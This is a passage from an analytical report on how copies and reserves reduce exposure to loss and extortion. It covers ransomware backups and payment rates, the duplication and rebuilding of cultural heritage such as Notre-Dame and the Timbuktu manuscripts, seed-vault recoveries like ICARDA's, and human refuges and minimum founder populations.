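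Attackers usually kept their promises to victims who paid. Of 119 such victims, three received no key, eight received one that was late, incomplete or at first unusable, and nine faced a further demand. Victims who faced a further demand nearly always lacked usable backups. One of them paid €10,000, and the attackers then asked for about €1.3 million, claiming that the price had been per server. That victim had no backups but spent €2.5 million to €3.5 million on recovery rather than pay again.

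### What victims report in surveys

Surveys are more recent and cover more countries, but the companies that commission them often sell security products. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) uses responses from 2,158 technology managers in 17 countries whose organizations suffered an attack in the previous year. Among the 1,214 organizations whose data the attackers encrypted, 66 per cent restored files from backups and 48 per cent paid and got data back. These figures add up to 114 per cent, so at least about 14 per cent did both.

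In the company's 2020 survey, 56 per cent had used backups and only 26 per cent had paid. Both shares have risen since, so wider use of backups has not been enough to reduce payments. Attackers may have become better at choosing victims, and many victims probably restored some systems from backups and paid to recover the rest.

Large organizations face rising ransom demands even as they recover faster. Pogorelec (2026), in *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million*, reports that backup use also rose in the latest Sophos study of enterprises. But across organizations of all sizes in the main 2026 survey, the median demand fell to $698,000.

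Estimates of how many victims pay vary widely. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Proofpoint in which 54 per cent of victims worldwide had paid.

| Source | Cases counted | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| SC Media | Proofpoint survey, published July 2026 | 54% |
| Sophos | Survey of victims with encrypted data, early 2026 | 48% |
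| Meurs and colleagues | Dutch police and recovery cases, 2019–2022 | 28% |
| Trent | Victims in 2025 | About 28% |
| Coveware | Its own cases, third quarter of 2026 | Just over 20% |

The surveys give the highest payment rates. Sophos counts only victims whose data the attackers encrypted, whereas Coveware also counts victims whose data was only stolen, and they pay less often. Coveware's clients also have professional advice, and companies that answer a survey may differ from those that call the police.

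### Three ways backups fail

Meurs told Computer Weekly that criminals always try to delete backups because they know that a company able to recover is less likely to pay (*Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student*). A backup on the same network and under the same administrator's password as the original can be lost in the same attack.

The shipping company Maersk nearly lost its network in June 2017, when NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware, spread through its computers. Maersk had about 150 servers that held the directory of its users and machines, and each copied its data to the others. As Andy Greenberg later reported in *Wired*, the attack wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. Staff carried its data to England and rebuilt the network from it. Paying the ransom would not have helped, because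 the attackers could not restore the files.

An organization with a perfect copy of every file may still need weeks to rebuild thousands of machines. In the Sophos survey, 55 per cent of victims recovered fully within a week, but 17 per cent took more than a month. The average cost of recovery, excluding any ransom, was $1.7 million.

Laszka's model leaves this out because it assumes that a victim loses the same amount of business whether it pays or restores. Suppose each day of downtime costs $50,000, and restoring takes 20 days but a key would get the business running in five. The key is worth $750,000 even if the backup is complete. If the backup is also missing the $250,000 of data from the earlier example, the key's value rises to $1 million. But a key may also work slowly. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the American East Coast, paid about $4.4 million for a key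 that was so slow that the company kept restoring from its own backups.

Victims who restore their files too hastily also risk a second attack. In two of the Dutch cases, victims restored their files without fully cleaning their systems, and ransomware hit them again within days.

**A backup restores the owner's files but does not stop thieves from publishing their copies.** Attackers can therefore extort an owner who has backups by threatening to publish the stolen files, without encrypting anything.

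### Paying for silence

In 2020 an extortionist demanded 40 bitcoin, then worth about €450,000, from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company whose patient records he had obtained. He published some of the records and later wrote to patients, asking most of them for about €200 each. Backups could not have made the records private again, however good they were.

Payment is a poor remedy too, because nobody can verify that thieves have deleted every copy, so *b* in the exposure formula is high. If publication would cost a company $1 million, with *w* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.6, paying is worth at most $200,000. If the thieves could prove deletion and reduce *b* to 0.1, they could charge up to $700,000, and the backup would not change either amount.

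Victims seem to have learned this from experience. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates what share of victims paid the group CL0P, which exploits a flaw in widely used software to steal data from many organizations at once. Close to 25 per cent paid after its first such campaign in 2021, close to 20 per cent after one in March 2023, and about 2.5 per cent after a much larger one a few months later. Coveware recorded no payments from victims of the next campaign, in 2024, though the stolen data were not very sensitive. In 2025 CL0P stole valuable business data, and most of the victims could not tell what it had taken, but it still received very little.

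These figures come from Coveware's own cases, and its parent company, Veeam, sells backup software, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. When police seized the systems of the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, they found data that the group had promised to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* describes that discovery and another case from June 2026. After someone reportedly paid for the deletion of data stolen from the software company Klue, it emerged that a second criminal group had kept samples and the names of the affected customers. In the autumn, leaked chats from the Silent Ransom Group identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret.

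TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* cites Coveware data showing that 19 per cent of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025 when attackers stole data without encrypting it. Coveware put the rate at 15 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, then a record low. The decline was due more to victims' distrust of the attackers than to better protection.

Organizations whose business depends on confidentiality still pay large ransoms. The Silent Ransom Group targeted prominent law firms in the spring of 2026 and obtained payments large enough to raise Coveware's average payment for the quarter to $1.88 million, while the median was $150,000. Data theft also raises the total cost of an attack. According to Computer Weekly, the average loss in Meurs's research was about €514,000, but €2.1 million when the attackers had also stolen data.

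### More copies, more to steal

Copying data protects against its loss but gives thieves more copies to steal. The table assumes that each copy has an independent 5 per cent chance of destruction and a separate 5 per cent chance of theft.

| Copies, including the original | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that thieves obtain at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |
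| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The last column does not matter for information that anyone may read. A museum that publishes scans of its manuscripts loses nothing when people download them. But a copy of a person, if anyone ever made one, would be another potential hostage. For secrets, the best number of copies is the smallest that makes loss acceptably unlikely.

Owners can improve on this trade-off by encrypting their backups, since a thief cannot read a copy without the key. But losing the only key makes every copy unreadable, and keeping spare keys gives a thief more chances to steal one. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key into parts, for example five, so that any three can rebuild it and any two reveal nothing about it. If each part has a 5 per cent chance of loss and a 5 per cent chance of theft, the owner has about a 0.12 per cent chance of losing too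 many parts to rebuild the key, and thieves have the same chance of collecting enough.

Encrypting backups does not protect the working files, which employees must be able to read. An attacker who takes over an employee's account can usually read them too. An organization can limit what such an attacker could steal by deleting data it no longer needs and giving each employee access only to the files their job requires.

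### Testing a backup

A useful first test is to assume that an attacker has the most powerful administrator's password and ask which copies would survive. At least one copy should be offline (physically disconnected from the network) or under an account that the main administrators cannot use. Automatic synchronization does not count as a backup, because it also copies damaged files.

The second test is whether anyone can change or delete the copy. Immutable storage blocks all changes for a fixed period, even by its owner. The period has to be longer than attackers are likely to hide in the network, or every surviving copy may already contain their software. In the Dutch cases, seven organizations suffered a second attack and recovered without paying. At least two of them had invested in better backups, including immutable ones, after the first attack. Seven others paid after a second attack,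 and most of them had not divided their networks into segments, so the attackers could reach the backups.

Staff should rehearse a full restoration on clean machines, without using the systems that an attack would disable. Opening a few sample files is not enough, since a database may need other software, passwords and licences before it runs. The rehearsal should record how old the restored data are and how many days pass before the organization can work normally. With an estimate of what each lost day costs, the owner can use these two figures to calculate the most that a decryption key would be worth before anyone sends a demand.

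## Recording, copying and rebuilding cultural heritage

A company can restore its files exactly, but a library with only a scan of a burnt manuscript recovers the words and perhaps the colours of the page, not the paper, ink or binding. In the exposure formula, a copy raises *r* only as far as it captures what the owner values. Moving the original out of danger, which is impossible for a cathedral, lowers *s* instead and preserves the whole object.

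### Moving the originals

Rebels captured Timbuktu, in northern Mali, on 1 April 2012. More than 35 family libraries there held manuscripts on Islamic law, mathematics, history and other subjects. The University of Hamburg's *Manuscripts* describes how the librarian Abdel Kader Haïdara and others smuggled about 285,000 items to the capital, Bamako, more than 700 kilometres away, between June 2012 and January 2013. They filled some 2,400 metal chests and usually put no more than two in a vehicle, which meant about 1,200 car journeys. Some manuscripts first left the city by donkey cart or canoe. The small loads made the work slow, but losing one car at a checkpoint would have meant losing less than 0.1 per cent of the collection. At least 95 per cent of the city's manuscripts survived. Arab News' *Saved from militants, Timbuktu’s famed manuscripts return home after 13 years* (2025) reports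 that militants destroyed more than 4,000.

Nobody knows exactly how many manuscripts there were to save. *Where We're Working*, by HMML, an American library that proposed digitizing the collection, puts the number at more than 200,000, while Religion News Service cites an estimate of 377,000 in private libraries alone. Without a full catalogue, owners can't tell what is missing.

Evacuation also exposed the manuscripts to a new danger, damp. Bamako is much more humid than Timbuktu, and the manuscripts stayed in their chests after they arrived. In August 2025 Mali's state-owned institute returned its 28,000 manuscripts to Timbuktu, partly because of the damp, although al-Qaeda fighters had attacked the city two months earlier. The private collections remained in Bamako.

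### Film and scans of documents

German archivists have copied important documents onto microfilm since 1961 and store the film in the Barbarastollen, a disused silver mine near Freiburg. The mine holds about 1.3 billion images in more than 1,600 steel containers, according to *Errichtung und Betrieb eines „digitalen Barbarastollens“ zum Schutz von Kulturgut* (2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service. It lies under 230 metres of rock and stays at about 10°C all year without air conditioning. Archivists expect the film to last at least 500 years. Anyone with a light and a lens can read it, and hackers cannot reach it. About 75 permanent staff select and film the documents, and the 2026 federal budget gives the states about €2.7 million for protecting cultural property.

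East Germany's copies fared worse. The country copied its archives onto acetate film and kept the film in a store near Potsdam, where mould grew in the temperature and humidity and made some of it unreadable. In the 1990s archivists copied the surviving images, about 244 million, onto polyester film and moved the new copies to the mine.

Most of the film is black and white, because colour film decays faster. Since 2010 archivists have used a durable colour film for maps and charters whose colours carry information. Two-thirds of the material comes from the state, so the collection contains little about everyday life. Companies can add their own records, but this takes time. Springer (2025), in *Im Kriegsfall Kulturgut in Kopie?*, reports that about 2,200 rolls from the steelmaker Krupp cover only 8 per cent of the company's archive.

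The collapse of Cologne's city archive on 3 March 2009 was the clearest test of the system. A year later archivists began putting digitized film from the mine online, so historians could read documents whose originals were damaged or missing. The archivists also collected copies that researchers had made for their own work. Rescuers recovered about 95 per cent of the holdings from the rubble, but restorers will need decades to repair them.

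Manufacturers may soon stop making microfilm and the chemicals to develop it. Michael Hollmann, president of the German Federal Archives, has proposed a digital successor that would also hold sound, film and three-dimensional models. It would keep four identical copies in four places, none of them reachable from the internet. The system would synchronize the copies continuously, so it would also need to keep older versions of each file.

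Most collections still have no digital copy. Heritage institutions in ENUMERATE, a European survey published in 2017, reported having digitized about 22 per cent of their collections on average. The US National Archives set a target of 500 million digitized pages by September 2026, less than 4 per cent of its roughly 13.5 billion. Germany's national portal, the Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek, listed more than 51 million objects in 2024, but nobody has counted all the objects it might eventually include.

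These shares limit how much protection a collection gets from its scans. Suppose a scan preserves 70 per cent of what a library values in a document, and the library has scanned 22 per cent of its holdings. If a fire destroys the building, *r* is only about 0.15, and the exposure in the earlier example falls from 63 to 53. The true effect may be larger because libraries often scan their most valued items first.

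### Copying Ukraine's websites

Digital copies of cultural heritage need protection too. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *SUCHO protecting digital cultural heritage in times of crisis* notes that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the servers holding these copies proved as vulnerable as the buildings holding the originals. On 1 March three researchers abroad launched Saving Ukrainian Cultural Heritage Online (SUCHO), whose volunteers used software that saves websites page by page. By June they had saved over 50 terabytes from more than 5,000 sites, including those of museums, monasteries and music academies.

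SUCHO's volunteers were too late to copy some Ukrainian websites. Gizmodo's *How SUCHO Stops Ukrainian Websites Vanishing* reported that spring that more than 15 per cent of the 3,000 websites the public had suggested were apparently already offline. But the volunteers copied the entire website of the State Archive of Kharkiv before it disappeared.

SUCHO's public accounts page, *Saving Ukrainian Cultural Heritage Online*, shows that the project spent about €42,000, or less than €10 a website, not counting volunteers' time and help from other organizations. The method captures only what an institution has put online, often at lower resolution than the institution's master files.

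### Laser scans and Notre-Dame

A laser scanner measures the distance from its tripod to millions of points on the surfaces around it. Software then combines scans from several positions into a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of everything the laser could reach. Andrew Tallon, an art historian at Vassar College, scanned Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris from about 50 positions, with a precision of around 5 millimetres (Couronne, 2019, *On American hard drives, a precise 3-D model of Notre-Dame*).

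On 15 April 2019 fire destroyed the spire and medieval roof frame of Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris, and the falling spire broke part of the stone vaulting. The rebuilding drew on several earlier surveys.

| Record | What it captured | Main use after the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Tallon's scan, 2010 | At least a billion points, roughly a centimetre apart | Rebuilding the vaults and one fallen arch |
| Scan by the firm Art Graphique et Patrimoine, 2014 | 3 to 5 billion points on the roof frame | Virtual model of the lost roof |
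| Survey by Rémi Fromont and Cédric Trentesaux, 2014 | Measurements of the roof frame | Building the new oak frame |

The figures for the scans' density come from Structurae's *Reconstruction of Notre-Dame*, the scanning firm's own account. Philippe Villeneuve, the cathedral's chief architect, said Tallon's scan let his team rebuild the vaults "without any hesitation" about their dimensions. Cook reports in *Leaving a Trace* that the scan also helped them design the wooden supports that held each vault and flying buttress. Guillem (2022), in *A collaborative work on the digital-physical anastylosis of the nave arch*, shows that researchers printed the outlines of the fallen arch's stones at full size on a tarpaulin. *Reconstructing the fallen arch of Notre-Dame* (2024) describes a test assembly of the surviving blocks on the ground, without mortar, to study the arch and see whether builders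 could reuse the blocks.

Notre-Dame's new roof relied on Fromont and Trentesaux's survey, according to The Art Newspaper's *Green wood, axes and oaks* (2024). GPS World's *3D point cloud guides restoration of Notre Dame Cathedral* therefore gives Tallon's scans too much credit when it calls them the only truly accurate measurements of the building. The roof also took more than 60 carpenters, 1,300 oaks and a way of shaping freshly felled timber with axes that had almost died out in France. Nobody could learn this technique from a point cloud, which shows only the shape of a beam. Volunteers had been reviving the technique in workshops since 1992.

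Researchers also lost evidence they had not yet collected. Épaud (2019), in *The Framework of Notre-Dame*, points out that no one had dated the roof's construction to the exact year, fully studied the tool marks or established where the oaks had grown. The medieval timber came from three building campaigns, starting in the 1160s. Scientists can recover some of the missing evidence from the charred remains, but not from the scans.

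Even with the scans, restoring the cathedral took more than five years and cost about €700 million, all from donations. The cathedral's owners also hardened it against fire by giving the new roof fire-resistant trusses and an automatic misting system.

### Replicas and reconstruction

In October 2015 the jihadist group Islamic State blew up the Roman triumphal arch at Palmyra, in Syria. The Oxford-based Institute for Digital Archaeology built a computer model of it from photographs. A machine then carved a six-metre replica from Egyptian marble, and the replica went on show in London in April 2016. The replica cost about £100,000, according to International Business Times' *Palmyra arch destroyed by Islamic State recreated in London*.

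The replica reproduced only the central opening of one side. RIBA Journal reports that Trafalgar Square's 12-tonne weight limit determined its size and that the institute chose Egyptian stone because it was cheaper. The V&A, a London museum that owns a smaller version, gives the scale as 70 per cent, while the University of Oxford's *Whose Heritage, Whose Reconstruction?* calls it one-third. Both may be right, since an object at 70 per cent of the original height has about a third of its volume. The archaeologist Judith McKenzie argued that Syrian craftsmen should rebuild the whole arch in Palmyra, at full size and in local stone. That would give local people income and restore more of the arch's role in Syrian life.

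German forces had destroyed more than 85 per cent of Warsaw's historic centre by early 1945. Polish architects had made measured drawings of the old buildings and hidden many in a monastery outside the city. They rebuilt from these drawings and from street scenes by the 18th-century painter Bernardo Bellotto, who sometimes altered what he saw. The market square reopened in 1953 and the Royal Castle in 1984. Builders put modern flats behind many of the recreated façades, and planners left out some of the crowded buildings at the back. Rebuilding the streetscape could not restore the community that had lived there, because most of the pre-war residents were dead or had scattered.

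The builders who replaced the Ottoman bridge in Mostar, Bosnia, had to reproduce its internal structure as well as its shape. Croat shelling destroyed the bridge, completed in 1566, on 9 November 1993. Earlier surveys had recorded its outline, and divers recovered original blocks from the river, though most were too damaged to reuse. Engineers who examined the remains found that iron clamps and pins, set in lead, had held the stones together. A surface scan would have missed most of these fastenings. The rebuilt bridge opened in July 2004 as part of a project that cost about $15 million.

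Militants smashed 14 of Timbuktu's earthen mausoleums in 2012, and local masons had restored them by 2015. The masons had photographs to work from, but they also knew how to do the work, because earthen buildings need regular repair and each generation had taught the next. If the militants had driven the masons away for good, the photographs would have been a much poorer backup.

### How archives fail

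A record can survive but become useless if nobody can open it. In 1986 the BBC marked the 900th anniversary of Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, with a digital portrait of Britain that cost about £2.5 million. It used special laser discs. By 2002 so few working players remained that researchers had to build software to imitate the old equipment, while scholars could still read the original Domesday Book.

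Other records depend too much on one person. Tallon died in November 2018, leaving about a terabyte of scans on hard drives. His former colleagues met to plan an inventory only a week before the fire. But he had sent a copy to the cathedral's previous architect by 2013, and his widow, Marie Tallon, made sure the rebuilding team had access to his work. The architects still had to interpret the scan, which one of them, Pascal Prunet, compared to a recording that "needs to be decrypted."

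Descriptions matter because a photograph of an unlabelled pot may be little help to anyone trying to identify or replace it. SUCHO (2025) opened all its saved websites to the public through a searchable database, but acknowledged that some descriptions were incomplete. Saving the websites took a few months, but storing them costs money every year, and SUCHO has appealed for funds to continue. At one point, its public accounts showed a balance of about €16,000, less than its yearly budget of about €18,000.

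Ownership can keep people from using a good copy. The team that combined the Notre-Dame records needed data-sharing agreements with several private and public organizations, according to CNRS News' *A Digital Twin for Notre-Dame*. In Berlin, the museum foundation that owns the bust of Nefertiti had a detailed scan but did not publish it. The artist Cosmo Wenman pursued the file for three years and received it in 2019, with a licence that barred commercial use. SUCHO considers itself only a temporary keeper of its data and wants to return it to Ukrainian institutions. Owners should settle the rights to a backup, and who may use it to rebuild, before a disaster.

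### Marking, refuges and the law

The 1954 Hague Convention, which more than 130 countries have joined, requires governments to prepare in peacetime to protect cultural property. A protocol added in 1999 lists measures they can take, including inventories, fire plans and arrangements for moving objects or protecting them where they are. In war, the convention restricts attacks on cultural property and its use for military purposes. A blue and white shield helps soldiers recognize protected sites.

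The convention also provides for refuges, which are buildings that shelter movable objects. Its strongest status, special protection, normally requires a site to be far from military and industrial targets and to have no military use. Only 14 sites, including the Barbarastollen, had this status in December 2023, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The 1999 protocol created a more accessible category, enhanced protection, which had 33 entries in April 2026.

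The convention allows an attack on cultural property if military necessity absolutely requires it. In 2017 appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia overturned convictions for the destruction of Mostar's bridge because they found it had been a military target. The International Criminal Court sentenced a militant, Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi, to nine years in prison for attacking Timbuktu's mausoleums, but only after they had been destroyed.

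Marking a site can also show an enemy what its owners value. According to the University of Hamburg, the rebels made destroying Timbuktu's manuscripts a priority once they learned that the manuscripts were connected with the city's World Heritage status and important to the West. This is a single account without testimony from the rebels, who also had religious reasons for their attacks. But it fits Schelling's point that a threat to hurt requires knowing what the victim treasures.

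The shield's effect therefore depends on who sees it. Suppose marking a museum lowers the chance of accidental damage from 10 to 4 per cent but raises the chance of a deliberate attack from 2 to 5 per cent. The total risk falls from about 12 to 9 per cent. If the chance of a deliberate attack rose to 10 per cent instead, the museum would be safer unmarked. The convention makes the emblem optional for most cultural property, so a government can leave it off when it expects an enemy to seek out treasured sites.

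### Evidence on leverage

Copies reduced the loss in Cologne and Paris, but neither disaster involved a demand. Islamic State did not offer to spare Palmyra's arch in exchange for a concession, and its videos of ruined monuments suggest that it wanted the destruction itself. A replica could still have made such attacks less rewarding. Roger Michel, the director of the Institute for Digital Archaeology, said the copy in London sent the message "that act of destruction is not final," according to Middle East Eye's *Palmyra's Triumphal Arch recreated in London's Trafalgar Square*.

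Events in Palmyra give that hope little support. Islamic State recaptured the city in December 2016 and soon destroyed part of its Roman theatre and the tetrapylon, a group of four pillared structures. The tetrapylon consisted mainly of modern replicas, according to BBC News' *Syria*, but the fighters apparently still thought it worth destroying. However, one small arch abroad was a weak test of Michel's claim, and nobody knows what the fighters would have destroyed without the arch.

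Hiding objects can shift the threat to the people who know where they are. In 2015 Islamic State held Khaled al-Asaad, Palmyra's 82-year-old former antiquities chief, for a month and tried to make him reveal where the city's treasures were hidden. He refused, and they beheaded him, The Independent reports.

The British Library is a rare case of a heritage institution that had copies when criminals demanded money from it. In October 2023 a ransomware group encrypted many of its systems, stole about 600 gigabytes of data and asked for roughly £600,000. The library had secure copies of its digital collections and did not pay, but it needed months to restore services because the attack had wrecked the systems needed to use the copies. It is hard to credit the copies with the refusal, since British policy already opposed paying. The group later published personal data about staff and users.

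## Seed vaults, gene banks, refuges and stockpiles

A living reserve is a backup that can grow. A packet of living wheat seed can produce a field of wheat within a few seasons, while a scan of a manuscript preserves the text but cannot produce another manuscript.

A reserve takes time to grow, and the owner goes without the lost goods in the meantime. If an attacker kills a herd of 1,000 animals and a protected reserve of 50 grows by 10 per cent a year, the herd will take about 31 years to recover. Starting from ten animals, it would take about 48. The longer the owner has to wait, the less a reserve reduces exposure.

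### Duplicate seeds in the Arctic

Gene banks store seeds and other plant material for farmers, researchers and breeders. More than 850 exist, according to Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, and one faulty freezer can put decades of work at risk. Many therefore send duplicate seeds to a vault that Norway opened in 2008 inside a mountain on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen.

A gene bank dries the seeds, seals them in foil pouches and ships them in boxes. Airport staff X-ray the boxes, and the vault's operators carry them down a 120-metre tunnel to a chamber at −18°C. The vault usually opens for deposits three times a year. Storage is free, and only the gene bank that deposited a box may open or withdraw it. Each sample represents one variety or wild population, and a second gene bank may not deposit the same one.

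The Svalbard Global Seed Vault held 1,401,285 samples in June 2026, according to *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026), from Norway's Ministry of Agriculture and Food. An October delivery of more than 16,000 brought the total to about 1.42 million. NordGen, the Nordic countries' gene bank, manages the deposits. Its *Annual Progress Report 2025* lists vault costs of about €350,000 for the year, or roughly 25 cents a sample, excluding the building and the work of growing the seeds.

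### How ICARDA rebuilt its collection

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept 141,052 samples at Tel Hadia, south of Aleppo in Syria. They included wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas, many from the region where farming began. When war broke out in March 2011, ICARDA already had more than 100,000 duplicates at Svalbard. Its staff sent another 14,363 in three shipments, the last in January 2014, and told the press nothing until the final one had left. By then Svalbard held duplicates of 116,476 samples, or 83 per cent of the collection. A further 13,939 samples that had no duplicate anywhere went to Turkey.

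The last staff had to leave later that year. The building was still intact in September 2015, but at least two armed groups have occupied it, and long power cuts have probably damaged the seeds. Without access, ICARDA could not use the collection even if the seeds survived.

ICARDA withdrew 38,073 samples from Svalbard in 2015, 54,354 in 2017 and about 24,000 in 2019. The packets held too few seeds to share with breeders, so staff in Morocco and Lebanon had to plant them, harvest the new seed and test it. Wheat and barley are fairly easy to regrow in bulk. Faba beans cross with nearby plants, so different strains have to grow in separate cages. Some species needed 200 cages stocked with bumblebees. The two sites regrew more than 30,000 samples a year.

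When ICARDA made its last withdrawal from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, it had already returned 42,729 fresh samples, according to the vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished*. By September 2020 it had regrown every sample it had stored there. At the end of 2025 it had 124,658 samples there, more than before the withdrawals. ICARDA will probably need until 2030 or later to produce enough seed of every variety to meet requests.

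This is strong evidence that the method works, but it is the only full test. Only two other gene banks have withdrawn samples for regrowing, ten in total. ICARDA also had international donors, two host countries and experienced staff who had escaped. A national gene bank that lost its scientists as well as its seeds would find recovery much harder.

### Kharkiv and Wad Medani

Ukraine and Sudan went to war with far fewer duplicates abroad.

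| Collection | Samples held | Duplicates at Svalbard | Share at Svalbard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICARDA, when its staff left in 2014 | 141,052 | 116,476 | 83% |
| Sudan, end of 2025 | Over 17,000 before the war | 4,727 | About 28% |
| Ukraine, October 2026 | Over 154,300 | About 3,555 | 2.3% |

Ukraine's main gene bank is in Kharkiv, near the Russian border. After an attack on it in 2022, Ukraine moved 51,000 samples, about a third of the national collection, to a temporary store in the west. This was possible because Russian troops never captured the city. FAO's *Ukraine opens new Duplicate Centre to safeguard national plant genetic resources* (2025) describes the permanent building that replaced the temporary store in November 2025.

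In October 2026 Ukraine sent 773 seed samples to the Svalbard vault. This was its first deposit there since the invasion (Xinhua, *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022*, 2026) and only its second ever (LB.ua, *Україна передала понад 770 зразків насіння до Всесвітнього сховища на Шпіцбергені*, 2026). At 773 samples a year, copying the rest of its collection would take nearly two centuries. NordGen's *Crucial genebank collection in Ukraine moved to safe location* recommends keeping duplicates in at least two places, one of them Svalbard.

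Sudan's gene bank, in Wad Medani, had less warning. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting the army, captured the city in December 2023, and the staff fled. When they returned in early 2025, looters had taken the freezers and torn open the pouches, leaving seeds all over the floor, according to Crop Trust's *Sudan’s National Genebank Begins Rebuilding as Famine Threatens* (2025).

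A second site in El Obeid had copies of most of the collection, but the same force was threatening that city. Middle East Eye's *From el-Obeid to the Arctic* describes how the staff prepared more than 2,000 samples to send abroad. They had a lorry driver hide the seeds under other goods to get them through checkpoints. The lorry took more than ten days to reach Port Sudan by unfamiliar roads, and the seeds travelled on by ordinary post. Some arrived in poor condition, and 1,884 entered the vault in February 2025.

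In October 2026 Sudan's agriculture minister said the country had recovered 70 per cent of the genetic material it had lost to the Rapid Support Forces, according to the news site Alnilin. The figure is the government's own, and recovered seed is useful only if it still germinates.

Nobody is known to have demanded a concession for any of these three collections, so they show how much duplicates save but not how duplicates affect bargaining. They still suggest roughly how exposed each owner was to extortion. In 2014 an armed group could have threatened ICARDA with little more than the cost and delay of regrowing most of its seeds. Someone able to destroy Ukraine's remaining stores could threaten varieties that exist nowhere else.

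### Frozen cells

Zoos and laboratories freeze living animal cells because most animals have nothing like a seed that a keeper can dry, freeze and plant. The largest collection, the Frozen Zoo in San Diego, dates from the 1970s and holds more than 10,000 cell cultures from over 1,000 species and subspecies.

Frozen cells have already helped a living population. Every black-footed ferret alive in 2020 descended from seven animals. That December, a domestic ferret gave birth to a clone made from the frozen cells of Willa, a wild-born female who died in 1988 and had no living descendants. Another of Willa's clones had kits in 2024, so her genes can now spread through the population.

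Bringing back an extinct animal is much harder. The last Pyrenean ibex, a female, died in 2000. Scientists cloned her using domestic goats and hybrids as surrogate mothers, and a kid was born in 2003, but it died within minutes because its lungs were malformed. Even a healthy kid could not have founded a herd, because all the cells came from one female.

**A genome also leaves out what animals learn from one another.** Brett Jesmer and colleagues reported in 2018 that fewer than 9 per cent of bighorn sheep migrated after people had recently moved them to new ranges, compared with 65 to 100 per cent in herds that had lived in the same place for two centuries. The relocated sheep had good genes but had not learned from other sheep where the spring grass grew. Their descendants took decades to work out the routes.

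### Protected wild areas

A forest depends on soil fungi, pollinators, predators and trees of different ages, and on how abundant each species is. Freezing the species one by one preserves none of these relationships. Protected areas can preserve them, and governments have designated about 17 per cent of the world's land and 8 per cent of its ocean, though many sites have little protection in practice.

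Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique lost more than 90 per cent of its large mammals during and after the civil war of 1977 to 1992, mostly because soldiers and hungry civilians hunted them. Restoration began in earnest in 2004, and managers brought in buffalo and wildebeest from other parks, which served as a reserve for Gorongosa's animals. Animal numbers have largely recovered, but restocking could not restore the former balance of species. Waterbuck, a large antelope that was once a small part of the total, now far outnumber every other large mammal.

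A single reserve can fail completely. In 1908 Massachusetts set up a reserve on the island of Martha's Vineyard, home of the last heath hens, a kind of North American grouse. Their number grew from fewer than 100 to about 2,000 by 1916. Then a fire swept through their breeding grounds, and a hard winter, hawks and disease killed many of the survivors. The last bird disappeared in 1932. A second flock on the mainland might have saved the heath hen.

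### Refuges for people

A refuge for people is a place where some would survive a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone else, and from which they could rebuild. In a 2015 paper, *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead was fairly sceptical about building special refuges. A refuge makes a difference only if the disaster is bad enough that people outside could not recover without it, yet mild enough to spare those inside. Beckstead thought few of the proposed catastrophes fell within that range. He also noted that government bunkers, submarines and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection.

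Suppose a pandemic kills everyone who is not isolated, and existing isolated groups have a 90 per cent chance of surviving and rebuilding. A new refuge with an independent 50 per cent chance would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent. If the disaster instead left 50 million survivors with a 99 per cent chance of recovery, the same refuge would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point.

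Island refuges are cheaper than bunkers because people already live and farm there. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, researchers in New Zealand, ranked 20 island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic in a paper published online in 2019. They scored each from 0 to 1 on characteristics such as population, distance from other land, food and energy supply, and political stability. Australia came first with 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.68 and Iceland with 0.64, and every other nation scored below 0.5. The ranking depends on which characteristics Boyd and Wilson chose and how they combined them. Distance protects against infection but not against a cold, dark climate after a nuclear war, which they studied separately.

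Some historical evidence supports island refuges. In November 1918 a ship from Auckland brought influenza to Western Samoa, and about a fifth of the population died. American Samoa, less than 100 kilometres away at the nearest point, turned ships away or quarantined them, and recorded no influenza deaths from the epidemic. However, isolation has to hold for as long as the disease is circulating elsewhere. COVID-19 reached a Chilean base in Antarctica in December 2020, although travellers to the continent were going through quarantine and testing.

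### How many founders a population needs

Estimates of the smallest viable founding group range from under 100 to tens of thousands, largely because they answer different questions. The genetic part of the problem has a simple formula. In a population that behaves like *N* randomly breeding adults, the share of genetic variation left after *t* generations is about

(1 − 1/(2N))^t

A population with an effective size (*N*) of 10 keeps about 60 per cent of its genetic diversity after ten generations, compared with 90 per cent for an *N* of 50 and 99 per cent for an *N* of 500. The geneticist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980 that a population needs an *N* of 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep adapting in the long term. Later researchers have argued for doubling both figures. *N* is usually well below the headcount because it excludes children, old people and those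 who never have children.

| Estimate | Founders | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi (2018) | 98 | A 6,300-year space voyage, with strict rules to prevent inbreeding |
| Jean-Marc Salotti (2020) | 110 | A Mars settlement, with the number set by the work needed to stay alive |
| Cameron Smith (2014) | 14,000 to 44,000 | A voyage of about 150 years, with free choice of partners and a margin for disasters |

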